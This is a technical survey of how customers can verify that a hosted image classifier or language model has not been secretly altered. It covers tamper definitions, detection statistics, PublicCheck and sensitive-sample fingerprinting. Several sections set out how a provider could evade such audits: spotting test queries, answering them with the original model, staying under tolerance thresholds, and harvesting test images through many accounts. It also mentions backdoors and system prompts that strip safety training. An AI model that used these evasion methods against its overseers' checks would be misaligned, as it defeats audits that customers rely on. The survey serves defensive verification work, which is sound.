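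Bruckner's own test uses a very narrow class of prompts, ten tasks in four languages that all have one-word answers. He measured 165 models for $34.44, or about $0.21 each, and a provider could make the same measurements for the same price. The provider could then answer any request for a random number by drawing from the recorded frequencies, without training anything. A provider with access to the real model could use it for these requests, because they are short and rare and cost almost nothing to answer honestly. The same objection applies to the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, which uses prompts for coin flips, digits and short random strings.

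Bruckner expects rewording to make filtering difficult, since there are endless ways to ask for a random color, but he leaves an experiment on this to future work. The provider needs to recognize only the type of request, which rewording doesn't change. Bruckner later makes a narrower claim, that imitating a model well even on this family of prompts comes close to running it, though he offers no cryptographic guarantee. The Gemma result is evidence against this claim too, although it comes from a different set of prompts. An imitator has to match the real model on customers' requests only if the test queries resemble those requests.

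### What schemes assume the provider cannot do

No scheme can catch a provider that can do anything, so each one assumes some limits on the provider. The most common assumption is that the provider hasn't seen the test queries in advance, because a provider that knows them can pass with a short list of correct answers. Wang and colleagues make a weaker assumption. They allow the adversary to already hold a collection of test images and require only that the unused ones stay secret.

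Most schemes also assume that the provider and the verifier don't collude. This assumption is safe when the traffic-sign firm checks its own classifier, but it may fail for customers who depend on an outside auditor, especially one that the provider pays. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes that earlier work on manipulated audits treats the auditor as trusted, and it studies a platform that acts through a corrupt auditor. Proofs of correct computation don't help here, because they can't show that the auditor fed in the model's real answers. The paper's system instead has several auditors report over many rounds and checks each new report against the history of the auditor who submitted it. *VeriLLM* also considers lazy verifiers, which approve results without checking them.

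Hoque and colleagues also assume that no one breaks into the verifier's storage, but customers can undermine this assumption. If the firm keeps its test images in cloud storage run by the provider that hosts its classifier, the provider may have access to them without breaking in.

Schemes in which the provider supplies a mathematical proof also assume that it can't solve certain problems believed to be computationally hard. *NanoZK* (2026) assumes the provider can substitute or shrink the model, make up outputs, forge proofs and watch the verifier's whole procedure before deciding where to cheat, but cannot compute discrete logarithms in large groups or find two inputs with the same hash. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but much of internet security relies on similar assumptions, and they are probably the safest in this list. They don't protect a check that relies on queries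 alone, because a provider can answer selectively without breaking any cryptography.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes a more specific limit, that the platform can't change its answer if the auditor repeats a question. The firm can easily test this for the traffic-sign classifier by sending the same image from a second account, since two different labels would be suspicious. The assumption doesn't suit the rented language model, which may answer the same prompt in two ways without any tampering.

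*IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider wants to save computation or inflate the bill, and that it cheats on at least 10% of queries. The paper excludes attacks that raise the provider's computing costs. That is reasonable for a provider trying to cut costs, but it leaves out the provider with the backdoored classifier, which would be willing to run two models to misclassify a few signs.

*FlashProve-Next* (2026) assumes one of the most powerful adversaries in this literature. The provider holds all the weights, keys and user data, may conspire with customers, and may retry a proof until it passes, up to a stated number of attempts. The scheme also requires no trust in any hardware vendor. In exchange, it guarantees less. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the generated tokens in every response, and the verifier would still accept the proof.

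## What counts as a successful tamper?

A provider tampers successfully when ordinary users receive the altered model's answers and the customer's check still passes. Hoque and colleagues build both conditions into their adversary's goal, and it helps to measure them separately. The reach of a tamper is the share of ordinary queries that the altered model answers:

$$R = \Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{the altered model answers } x],$$

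where $D$ is the distribution of ordinary queries. Concealment depends on the check. A statistical test sometimes flags honest providers too, often by design 5% of the time. A tamper is fully concealed from a test if the test flags the provider no more often than that.

A provider can reach every user with an altered model and still fail to conceal the change. In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, installing a backdoor changed the labels of 49.76% of PublicCheck's test images. Suppose the traffic-sign firm sends ten such images to a provider that runs every input through the backdoored classifier. If the labels change independently, there is about a 99.9% chance that at least one will be wrong, so the firm will probably find out almost at once.

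A provider can also have concealment without reach. If its detector treats every query as a possible check and sends it to the saved original, the provider passes every check, but no user gets an answer from the altered model. Most real cases would fall in between. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from two 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from their 8-bit copies, then applied Model Equality Testing. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit copy, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, as it would for an honest provider. A provider that did this would be fully concealed from that test, but would cut costs on only a fifth of its traffic.

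Reach doesn't measure how many answers change. In Hoque and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning only the last layer of a classifier changed 0.24% of ordinary labels, so even with $R = 1$, only about one user in 400 would see a different label.

### Competing definitions of "altered"

Researchers don't agree on what makes a model altered. The strictest definitions compare the setup itself. Hoque and colleagues count a classifier as modified if its weights are different. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model with a full specification of the architecture, weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and random seed that determines which tokens the software draws. Ristea and Mavroudis use a broader definition that includes anything that may materially affect the behavior under evaluation.

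Changing a model's weights doesn't always change its behavior. If somebody swaps two neurons in a hidden layer along with their connections, the weight file and its hash change, but mathematically the model computes the same function. A new system prompt, by contrast, changes the answers but not the weights.

Other researchers therefore compare behavior. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) counts a model as different if its distribution of answers to any prompt differs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the same criterion and explicitly includes changes of hardware and software, because any systematic difference could disrupt an application or make research impossible to reproduce.

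Cai and colleagues consider only prompts from the distribution that the user cares about. If a provider switches from the agreed model to another only when a prompt mentions a certain company, the service is altered for everyone under Zhu and colleagues' definition, but under Cai and colleagues' definition it is unaltered for a customer whose prompts never mention the company. *IMMACULATE* calls a server dishonest only if it deviates on at least a fraction $\alpha$ of prompts.

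The loosest definition depends only on which model is running. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents SUMMARK, a watermarking scheme that defines a model's identity as its family and parameter count. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* similarly looks for a different, cheaper base model. It leaves out changes to temperature, decoding and reasoning effort on the grounds that a gateway billing by the token makes no extra profit from them. That is doubtful for reasoning effort, because a relay that charges a flat fee, or reports more tokens than it used, would profit from cutting it.

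### One 4-bit copy, six verdicts

Suppose a provider promises the 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight but answers every request with a 4-bit copy. In the table, $P$ is the agreed model's distribution of answers and $P'$ is the served model's. The table also uses $\phi$ for the specification, $\theta$ for the weights, $\pi$ for the customer's distribution of prompts, $f$ for the family and $n$ for the number of parameters.

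| What must differ | Formula | Is the 4-bit copy altered? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification (Karvonen and colleagues) | $\phi' \ne \phi$ | Yes, because precision is part of it |
| The weights (Hoque and colleagues) | $\theta' \ne \theta$ | Yes, because rounding changed them |
| Answers to some possible prompt (Zhu and colleagues, Chauvin and colleagues) | $\exists x: P'(\cdot \mid x) \ne P(\cdot \mid x)$ | Yes |
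| Answers to the customer's prompts (Cai and colleagues) | $P'(\cdot \mid x) \ne P(\cdot \mid x)$ for some $x \sim \pi$ | Almost certainly, though perhaps only slightly |
| Answers to a minimum share of prompts (*IMMACULATE*) | $\Pr_x[\text{served answer} \ne \text{agreed answer}] \ge \alpha$ | Yes, if the provider promised 16 bits |
| The family or size (SUMMARK) | $(f', n') \ne (f, n)$ | No |

SUMMARK's threat model deliberately treats lower precision as a variant within the same model identity, and SUMMARK tests for it separately. *IMMACULATE* instead lists running a model in FP8, an 8-bit number format, as an attack if the provider advertised the 16-bit format BF16. A provider that advertised BF16 but ran FP8 could therefore pass an audit under SUMMARK's definition and fail one under *IMMACULATE*'s, with both auditors correct.

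How much the customer notices depends on the prompts. Zhu and colleagues replaced a growing share of a model's answers, from none to all, with answers from a quantized copy and recorded how often their test flagged a change. They averaged the results over all shares to get a score between 0 and 1, on which a test that flagged 5% of cases at random would score about 0.05. For a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.392 on everyday chat prompts, 0.297 on math problems and 0.136 on programming tasks. The test reads only the first 30 tokens of each answer, and by this measure the copy's were much closer to the original's on code than in conversation.

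Some customers may care only about whether the answers are right. Cai and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU and 35.57% on a set of math problems, while an 8-bit copy scored 77.84% and 35.61%. The same change lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3's math score from 20.43% to 15.24%. A customer who judges by scores would probably accept the larger model's 8-bit copy, but these figures don't cover 4-bit copies. Customers can also learn little from a benchmark score about whether quantization has made a model less safe.

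Which flags count as false alarms also depends on the definition of a successful tamper. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applied its audit to pairs of providers offering the same model, flagged 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed the differences to quantization and low-level code. Those flags are correct if the audit is meant to detect any difference in the providers' outputs, but they are errors if it is meant to detect a switch to a cheaper base model, which is the audit's own purpose.

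Whether a change counts as a tamper should depend on the offer the customer accepted. If the provider promised 16-bit weights, serving a 4-bit copy is a tamper. If it promised only "Llama-3-70B-Instruct", the customer can point out that the developer published 16-bit weights, and the provider can reply that it never mentioned precision, a dispute that statistics can't settle.

### How much each tamper changes

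A tamper that changes many ordinary answers is easier to find. For image classifiers, including some trained on German traffic signs, Hoque and colleagues measured this change as the share of ordinary images whose top label changed. No equally simple measure exists for language models, so the right-hand column below describes how well particular tests could detect each change.

| Tamper | Ordinary labels changed in a classifier | Visibility in a language model's output |
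|---|---|---|
| Another model | not measured | High: a text classifier is right about 98% of the time |
| Smaller sibling | not measured | Fairly high: about 80% |
| Quantization | 21.09% | Low at 8 bits: about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Pruning | 11.61% | Depends on the share of weights removed |
| Backdoor, trigger absent | 6.44% | Can be very low |
| Flipped bits | 2.33% | Not measured |
| Fine-tuning | 0.24% (last layer only) | Visible after one pass through 500 examples |
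| Hidden system prompt | does not apply | High for prompts that remove safety limits |
| Changed decoding settings | does not apply | From low to high, depending on the setting |
| Over-reported tokens | does not apply | None |

The text-classifier figures come from Cai and colleagues, who cite earlier work for the 98% and 80% and ran the quantization test themselves. The fine-tuning and hidden-prompt results come from Zhu and colleagues. Their test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 against three system prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, more than twice its score for the 4-bit Gemma. Chauvin and colleagues list three real incidents from 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of xAI's Grok with a modified system prompt. xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

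In the classifier column, the largest changes come from quantization and pruning, which are common ways to save money. Hoque and colleagues rounded weights to between 8 and 4 bits and pruned between 5% and 40% of them, so the averages include some crude versions. The hostile changes were smaller. Redirecting one chosen image to the wrong class altered 0.86% of other labels, and flipping at most five bits in the stored weights altered 2.33%. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. A customer who ignores changes below 5% would detect the average cost-saving change but miss the attack that redirected one image.

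Whether a change counts as small also depends on the test used to detect it. Chauvin and colleagues built 58 altered versions of each of five small language models to measure how much a provider must change a model before a test reliably detects it. When they removed weights, Model Equality Testing detected the change only once about half were gone, and a set of algebra questions once about one in 16 were gone. A test that uses log-probabilities detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, as well as a single step of fine-tuning. A change that is invisible in the text can therefore be plain in the log-probabilities.

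Over-reporting tokens is a special case. Some providers hide a reasoning model's intermediate text but charge for it, so they can add tokens to the bill without changing the answer. *IMMACULATE* formally treats this as a kind of model substitution, in which the served model takes extra steps that produce nothing. It is simpler to call it billing fraud, because the provider serves the agreed model and no study of its answers would reveal the problem.

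### Honest providers also change the output

Under a literal reading of the strict behavioral definitions, almost every provider would count as tampering. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the sum. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits computes $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100$, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but $100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101$. On a real server, the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and the number of other requests in the same batch. If a difference in rounding changes one token, every token after it may differ.

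The effect is not rare. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through Qwen-3-235B, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several API services with the same setting and found that the outputs never exactly matched those from their own copies of two models.

Small technical differences can also set off a statistical test. Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of Nvidia graphics chip. Model Equality Testing, which should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, did so in 8.4% to 14.2% of trials. Zhu and colleagues' own test did so in 5.8% to 9.4%. Model Equality Testing also flagged Mistral-7B on Hugging Face's inference service in every trial, when the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the test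 flagged the model in 21.1% of trials.

A workable definition therefore needs a tolerance. Let $S$ be a score for how far the served answers lie from the reference. The verifier first measures $S$ on setups that it accepts as honest, then picks a threshold $\tau$ that these setups rarely exceed:

$$\text{flag the provider if } S > \tau.$$

Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold this way, and the tolerance made some changes harder to detect. For one of their models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they accepted two types of chip as honest. That widened the honest range so much that a small change of temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1, became hard to tell from a change of chip. (Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is.) When the provider and the verifier used the same type of chip, the test worked well again.

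Any change that scores below $\tau$ passes, whatever its purpose, so a provider can tamper undetected by staying under that threshold. Serving an 8-bit copy may already do so. Zhu and colleagues' test scored 0.049 against 8-bit Gemma-2-9B, no better than random flagging, and it flagged the unaltered model on a different graphics card in 6.0% of trials. The test was no more sensitive to halving the precision than to changing the graphics card.

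A provider might also try to widen the tolerance. If it persuades the verifier to accept an unusual chip or an aggressive software optimization as honest, $\tau$ rises and other changes can fall within it. The verifier should therefore decide which setups count as honest and keep the list short. A tolerance on an average can also miss a backdoor that affects one input in a million, because such a backdoor barely changes the average.

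Chauvin and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. They allow for random fluctuation between identical requests but count any lasting shift as a change, even one caused by a new chip or driver. They checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At one provider, Nebius, they found seven likely changes in a combined 8.2 years of tracking across 36 endpoints. They do not try to determine whether a given change was a software update or a switch to a cheaper model. That distinction hardly matters to a researcher who needs reproducible results, but it does matter to a customer who wants to accuse someone of tampering.

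### Covert and disclosed changes

Many undisclosed changes are ordinary maintenance. Ristea and Mavroudis mention gradual rollouts, trials of two versions on different users, and separate setups for different countries. None of these has to be dishonest, but they can leave a customer who relied on last month's evaluation in the same position as one who has been cheated. Ristea and Mavroudis also describe a provider that changes the setup, tunes it to give the old answers to likely test queries, and classifies the result as the same system, so the provider doesn't consider the change a substitution.

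The same behavior can be a product feature if the provider discloses it. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT, its consumer app, would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI promised more helpful answers, not lower costs.

A test of the outputs can't tell this from cheating. Zhu and colleagues describe a dishonest provider by the mixture

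$$P'(y \mid x) = (1 - q(x))\,P(y \mid x) + q(x)\,P_{\text{alt}}(y \mid x),$$

where $P_{\text{alt}}$ is the other model and $q(x)$ is the chance that it answers prompt $x$. The formula fits announced routing equally well. The only difference is whether the customer knew about $P_{\text{alt}}$ and agreed to $q$.

A provider can abuse a vague announcement. If it says that "some" requests go to another model, the statement is true whether $q$ is 1% or 40%, and a customer who detects the other model has proved only what the provider already admitted. To check that the provider does what it announced, a verifier needs to know which prompts may go to which model. It can then test the remaining prompts, where $q$ should be zero.

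## What must the customer have and keep secret?

A check on a hosted model compares its answers with those from a model the customer holds, those from a service the customer trusts, or a record of earlier answers. The customer must also know which settings produced both sets of answers, keep its test queries secret, and send them without revealing that it is testing. If any of these conditions fails, the check can pass a tampered model or wrongly flag an honest provider.

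### A reference to compare with

The traffic-sign firm is in the best position because it has the original classifier and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output moves when each weight changes slightly. He et al. use gradients to search for images that react strongly to such changes. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) use the term "markers" for inputs that are likely to change class when the weights change. The firm stores the markers with the original model's labels, and a single different label from the API shows that the model has changed.

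The firm has to keep the exact file it uploaded. When Wang and colleagues retrained a classifier on the same data from different starting values, five test images were enough to tell the new model from the old one. A firm that retrained its classifier, saved over the old copy and checked the hosted model against the new one would therefore accuse an honest provider of altering it.

For the renter of the 70-billion-parameter model, the main obstacle is the cost of running a reference copy. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the customer requests one answer from the API for each of 100 prompts and generates 100 answers per prompt on its own copy. It scores every answer by how highly the reference model ranked each token, then records the API answer's position among the 100 local ones on a scale from 0 to 1. If both sides run the same model, these positions spread evenly across the scale. The customer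 has to generate 10,000 short answers. Zhu and colleagues did this with one graphics card, but their largest model had 11 billion parameters.

A customer whose only chip is too small for the 16-bit model might run the reference at 4 bits instead. That would make the test misleading, because an honest 16-bit provider would differ from the reference, while a provider secretly serving a 4-bit copy might match it.

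Another provider's endpoint can also serve as the reference, with some loss of accuracy. Bruckner measured the distance between two sets of one-word answers. When both sets came from the same mix of providers, two samples of one model were closer than samples of two different models 97.1% of the time. With a reference from a different provider, the figure fell to 88.0%. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers compared on the same model were further apart than some pairs of different models. When two providers differ like this, the customer can't tell from the comparison which one is at fault.

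For a closed model bought through a relay, the reference is the developer's official endpoint, which Miao assumes is trustworthy. But many customers of resellers live where the developer doesn't sell, so the people with the most reason to check may be unable to reach that endpoint. *AgentProv* (2026), which tests a model by the software tools it selects, acknowledges that its method doesn't apply to a closed model without a trusted reference channel.

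A customer who rents directly from the developer has only its own record of past answers. Le Merrer and Trédan's definition of a stable model describes what such a record can establish. A model $M$ first observed at time $t_0$ is stable if

$$M_t(x) = M_{t_0}(x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ and every later time } t.$$

A provider that has always served the wrong model is stable by this definition. Updates can also hide later changes. Bruckner points out that references go out of date when a model changes, so the verifier must collect them again. After each announced update, the customer must replace its record with one collected from whatever the provider now serves, which gives the provider another chance to start cheating unnoticed.

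Comparing a hosted model with other public models sometimes offers a clue to its identity. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was at a distance of 0.141 from the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. The typical distance was 0.140 between two samples of the same model and 0.463 between different models. He reports this as a statistical finding rather than an accusation, and one-word answers alone can't prove that the two models are the same. A customer could find such a match only if it can query the hidden model elsewhere.

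### The same settings and the same conversation

A language model's text depends on its decoding settings, such as temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens. It also depends on the chat template, the fixed text that the serving software wraps around each message to mark who is speaking, so a reference with a different template in effect receives a different prompt.

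Zhu and colleagues assume that the customer knows these settings. Their test also flags a model that runs at a different temperature or top-p from the reference. They consider this desirable because a provider that ignores the requested settings isn't delivering what the customer ordered. But a customer that guesses the provider's defaults wrongly will get the same flag, so it should state every setting in its requests. Some providers ignore the stated settings. When Bruckner asked every endpoint to turn off reasoning, 14 combinations of model and provider still returned reasoning text. Miao notes that a black-box test can't tell whether a difference comes from another model, a hidden prompt or an added tool.

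To check a model during a long conversation, the customer also needs reference answers collected after the same messages. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) compared nine models' answers to simple test questions at the start of a conversation and several turns in. When asked for a random digit, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model mostly chose 3 in new conversations (94%) and 7 in long ones (77%). An auditor using reference answers from new conversations would have flagged an unaltered Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations and an unaltered Gemma in all of them.

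A detector can also miss a real substitution, because a model that takes over a conversation picks up the style of the earlier replies. A text classifier recognized Claude Haiku 5.5 as a substitute for Sonnet in 87% of cases when Haiku had written the whole conversation, but in only 54% when it had taken over from Sonnet.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the customer's actual conversation to the official endpoint several times and ranks the relay's reply among the official ones. With four official replies, an honest relay's reply has a 20% chance of ranking last, so one turn is weak evidence and LINEUP combines several. Over four turns, it flagged 5.6% of honest sessions and 81% of sessions with a substitute model, and the 16 official replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. The customer can't collect the official replies in advance and has to send its users' conversations to a second company.

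### Detailed and repeatable answers

When a provider returns less detail, small changes are harder to detect, especially for customers who rent a closed model. Zhu and colleagues' test needs only text from the API, but it takes token probabilities from the customer's own copy of the model, which these customers don't have. If the provider withholds log-probabilities, they also can't use Chauvin and colleagues' much more sensitive test.

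Hidden reasoning further reduces the detail a customer can see. Bruckner found that some well-known chat endpoints used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer but showed no reasoning. He excluded them because he couldn't tell whether the model gave the word directly or after a hidden calculation.

Stored answers are useful only if the original model would give them again. Le Merrer and Trédan argue that a check on a deterministic classifier can't produce a false alarm, since the owner knows the correct labels and any difference means the model has changed. This is probably a little too strong for real servers, because many markers lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a rounding difference between chips could change the label. The firm can reduce the risk by running its markers on several kinds of hardware and discarding any whose label varies.

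A customer renting a language model can't get the same repeatability by turning off the randomness. With temperature set to zero, Bruckner got the same answer every time in 90.4% of his groups of repeated questions within a single provider, and in 84.5% when he pooled providers. A customer that stored one provider's answers and expected another to reproduce them would sometimes accuse an honest provider. Tests of language models therefore compare distributions of answers, which takes more queries.

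### Enough queries

Suppose a tamper changes the label of each marker with probability $p$, independently of the others. Le Merrer and Trédan calculate that $s$ markers detect it with probability $1-(1-p)^s$, so a customer who wants confidence $c$ needs

$$s > \frac{\log(1-c)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For 99% confidence, the firm needs seven markers if $p$ is 0.5 and 459 if $p$ is 0.01. It needs more if the markers all test the same part of the boundary, because they then tend to change together or not at all.

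Price rarely prevents a customer from testing. Miao's test reuses stored reference answers and sends 250 requests to the relay, which cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models in the cost analysis. But extra queries reduce errors by less and less. Bruckner set his threshold so that the test wrongly rejected honest endpoints as often as it wrongly accepted impostors. Both error rates were 23.3% with one question in one language, 10.6% with eight question-language combinations and still 7.3% with all 40. A customer can't remove the remaining errors simply by spending more on the same questions.

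### Secret tests and inconspicuous accounts

Sending a marker reveals it to the provider, so the firm uses up its supply as it tests. With some methods, the provider can also use revealed markers to help an altered model pass tests with unused ones. Wang and colleagues trained an altered classifier on leaked images made by He and colleagues' method, along with their correct labels. The classifier then passed the test on more than 80% of images made that way.

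The stored labels need protection too. An intruder who replaces them with the altered model's labels hides the tampering, and one who changes them at random makes an honest provider look guilty. The firm can detect either change with an ordinary file hash, because it computes the hash on its own file. It should store the hash separately from the markers.

Keeping the markers secret does not help if the provider can tell which account is running the tests, because it can serve that account the original model. The tests would be easy to identify if the firm sent them from its office under a separate account while its cars sent photographs from the road. The firm should send markers under the cars' account, over the same network and at the usual rate. A company whose product sends thousands of prompts a day can hide 100 test prompts among them, but an outside auditor has no such traffic and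 must create it or borrow a customer's account.

### PublicCheck: a check for customers without the model

PublicCheck, which Wang and colleagues first posted in 2022, is a scheme for customers who have no copy of the image classifier they use. They may have bought access through a broker who has no copy either. The developer has a copy but may not want to run checks for every customer.

The threat model separates two adversaries. The integrity adversary replaces the original model with an altered one. It may be the provider or an outsider, and it may act while the model is in transit to the cloud, in storage or running behind the API. The verification adversary tries to make the altered model pass the customer's check. It may pick out test queries and change the replies, forge the stored answers, or train the altered model to answer test images correctly. A dishonest provider can be both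 adversaries, but an intruder who swaps a file may be only the first. Test images whose answers change when the model is altered are enough against such an intruder, but a customer who also suspects the provider needs images that the provider can't recognize.

A trusted third party runs a verification server. The developer sends it the original classifier and an encrypted sample of training data, and gives the broker a key that lets the server decrypt the sample. The server then produces many test images with correct labels. A customer pays for about seven image-label pairs, sends the images to the provider's API and compares the returned labels with the correct ones, where any mismatch means the model has changed.

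The server makes the images with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder $E$ compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder $D$ turns such a list back into an image.

1. The encoder turns a real photograph $x$ into its list of numbers, $z = E(x)$.
2. The server looks for the smallest shift $\mu$ in those numbers that makes the original classifier $f$ change its label:

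$$\mu = \arg\min_{\Delta z} \|\Delta z\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(D(z+\Delta z)) \ne f(D(z)).$$

3. It draws random shifts from a normal distribution centered on $\mu$, with a standard deviation of 0.05 by default, and decodes them into images. Some fall just short of the boundary between two classes and keep the old label. Others fall just past it.
4. It keeps the images that look enough like real examples of their class, about a quarter of the total, and records the label that $f$ gives each one.

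An altered model has slightly different boundaries, so images close to the original boundaries are likely to change label. The search in step 2 uses the classifier's outputs and not its weights, so it also works on a model supplied as a sealed program. Changing the numbers in $z$ changes features such as texture or color across the whole image, whereas older methods add noise to individual pixels.

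Wang and colleagues tested PublicCheck against three kinds of backdoor and one kind of pruning, on classifiers for handwritten digits, small color photographs and faces. The API returned only the top label. Five test images were enough to detect every altered model, or seven when all came from a single class. On a pruned photograph classifier, two PublicCheck images detected the change 98% of the time, compared with 84.4% for two images made by He and colleagues' method, which needs the weights to compute gradients. At least for pruning, a customer without the weights may be able to detect a change as well as the owner can.

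In the tests at the default setting, one image detected 59.0% of tampers and two detected 94.9%, which is hard to explain because two independent images that each detect 59.0% would together detect only 83%. Wang and colleagues say each image tests a different part of the boundary, but that would make the images independent at best. The main result doesn't depend on this, since six independent images would still detect 99% of tampers.

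PublicCheck tested a provider that had up to 2,000 leaked test images per class. A classifier trained to recognize such images did no better than guessing, and an altered model trained on the leaked images passed less than 2% of new ones. Later detectors by Hoque and colleagues, which read the model's internal values, did recognize PublicCheck's test images.

### What the trusted server adds

PublicCheck requires the customer to trust the server instead of the provider, and it gives attackers a new target. The server holds a second copy of a model that the developer may want to keep private, and it holds decrypted training data while it trains the autoencoder. When Wang and colleagues tested a provider that stole the data and built its own generator, the altered model passed less than 1% of test images.

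Theft of the unused test images would be much worse, because the provider could look up the correct labels. The leak tests don't cover this case, since they measured success against newly made images.

Without a copy of the classifier, the customer also cannot check the labels it bought from the server. A careless or dishonest server operator could supply wrong labels and make an honest provider look guilty, or pass the stock to a dishonest provider. Wang and colleagues leave two further problems out of scope: how the parties exchange keys safely, and hijacked accounts that overload the server with requests.

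Sharing test images among many customers creates another weakness. PublicCheck's once-per-user rule allows the server to sell the same image to several users. If it has 10,000 images and 1,000 customers have each tested with seven chosen at random, the provider has seen about half the stock. There is then a 99% chance that the next customer's seven images include at least one the provider has already received from another account. Unrelated customers seldom send identical photographs, so one match is a strong sign of a test. If all seven arrive together, the provider can answer the whole set with the original model.

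This works best if the provider serves the original model for several months, records every image, and changes the model only after seeing most of the stock of test images. It can also buy test images under other names. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting each client to, for example, ten checks a day, but at seven images a check, 100 accounts could still collect 7,000 images daily.

The server can avoid both problems by never selling an image twice. A laptop with a graphics chip makes a small test image in about two seconds, so serving 1,000 customers would take roughly four hours of computing. The provider could still buy images to learn what the method's output looks like.

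### Who can meet each assumption

| Assumption | Who can meet it | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted reference model | The owner of an uploaded model; the renter of an open-weight model, with suitable hardware; the renter of a closed model only through an official endpoint it trusts | A deception that began before the first test goes unnoticed |
| Known precision, decoding settings and chat template | The owner; the renter of an open-weight model if the provider discloses them; the renter of a closed model only in part | An honest provider fails the test |
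| The same conversation history | Anyone who can query the reference during the test | Honest models fail in long conversations, and substitutes are harder to spot |
| Enough detail in the output | Depends on the provider; a local copy makes up for some of the loss | Small changes take more queries or stay hidden |
| Repeatable answers | The owner of a classifier, in most cases; seldom the renter of a language model | Comparison with stored answers produces false accusations |
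| Enough queries | Almost any customer | The test misses small changes |
| Secret, unused test queries | The owner; a PublicCheck customer only if the server protects its stock | The provider looks up the correct answers |
| Intact stored answers | Anyone who stores them safely and checks their hash | A tamper passes, or an honest provider looks guilty |
| Inconspicuous accounts | Customers with steady traffic of their own; outside auditors with difficulty | The provider serves the original model to the verifier alone |
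| An honest, secure verification server | No PublicCheck customer can confirm it | The check can fail in either direction without the customer knowing |

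## Can test queries pass for ordinary ones?

A provider can answer selectively only if it can tell test queries from ordinary ones. Researchers have therefore tried from the start to make test images that look like ordinary photographs, and for years they judged the resemblance by eye. Newer evidence suggests that a provider with access to the model can recognize such images anyway. Part of the reason is that an image for which the model's output is unusually sensitive to changes in the model differs from ordinary images in a way the provider can, in principle, measure.

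### The first sensitive fingerprints

In 2019, He and colleagues published Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting (SSF), which started this line of work. It suits a customer like the traffic-sign firm, which has the original classifier and wants to send only a few queries. An ordinary photograph is a weak test because an altered classifier usually gives it the same label as the original would. SSF starts from a photograph and adjusts its pixels until the model's output is as sensitive as possible to changes in the weights.

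Let $W$ be the weights the firm wants to protect, $f(W,x)$ the model's outputs for image $x$, and $\Delta w$ the provider's change. The ideal test image would maximize

$$\|f(W+\Delta w,\,x) - f(W,x)\|^2 .$$

The firm can't calculate this because it doesn't know $\Delta w$. If the change is small, however, each output $f_i$ moves by roughly its gradient times the change:

$$f_i(W+\Delta w,\,x) - f_i(W,x) \approx \left(\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right)^{T} \Delta w .$$

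If $\Delta w$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared movement is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Adding up all the outputs gives the sensitivity of the image,

$$S(x) = \sum_i \left\|\frac{\partial f_i(W,x)}{\partial W}\right\|^2 .$$

The unknown change has dropped out, so the firm can compute $S$ from its own copy of the model. It then solves

$$\max_x \; S(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad x \in [0,255]^m, \quad \|x - v_0\| \le \epsilon,$$

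where $v_0$ is the original photograph and $m$ is the number of pixel values. The first constraint keeps the pixel values valid, and the second keeps the image close to the photograph. The program moves the pixels uphill in small steps and stops when the image has drifted too far or after 1,000 steps. He and colleagues needed about 3.2 seconds per image. They counted only the weights in the last layer, because every attack known to them changed that layer.

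One image can't catch everything. If the provider's change happens to be at right angles to the gradient, the output barely moves, however large $S$ is. Inactive neurons cause a similar problem. Many networks replace negative values with zero, so for any given image a good share of the neurons output nothing. Suppose a score is $z_c = \sum_j w_{cj} h_j$, where $h_j$ is the output of neuron $j$. Then

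$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial w_{cj}} = h_j ,$$

and if $h_j$ is zero, the provider can change $w_{cj}$ without affecting the score. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, a longer version of the same work, derive this in general form.

The firm therefore makes a few hundred candidate images and chooses a handful that together activate as many neurons as possible. The program first picks the image that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most new neurons, because finding the best possible set would take too long. For a face-recognition network, ten images chosen this way activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons.

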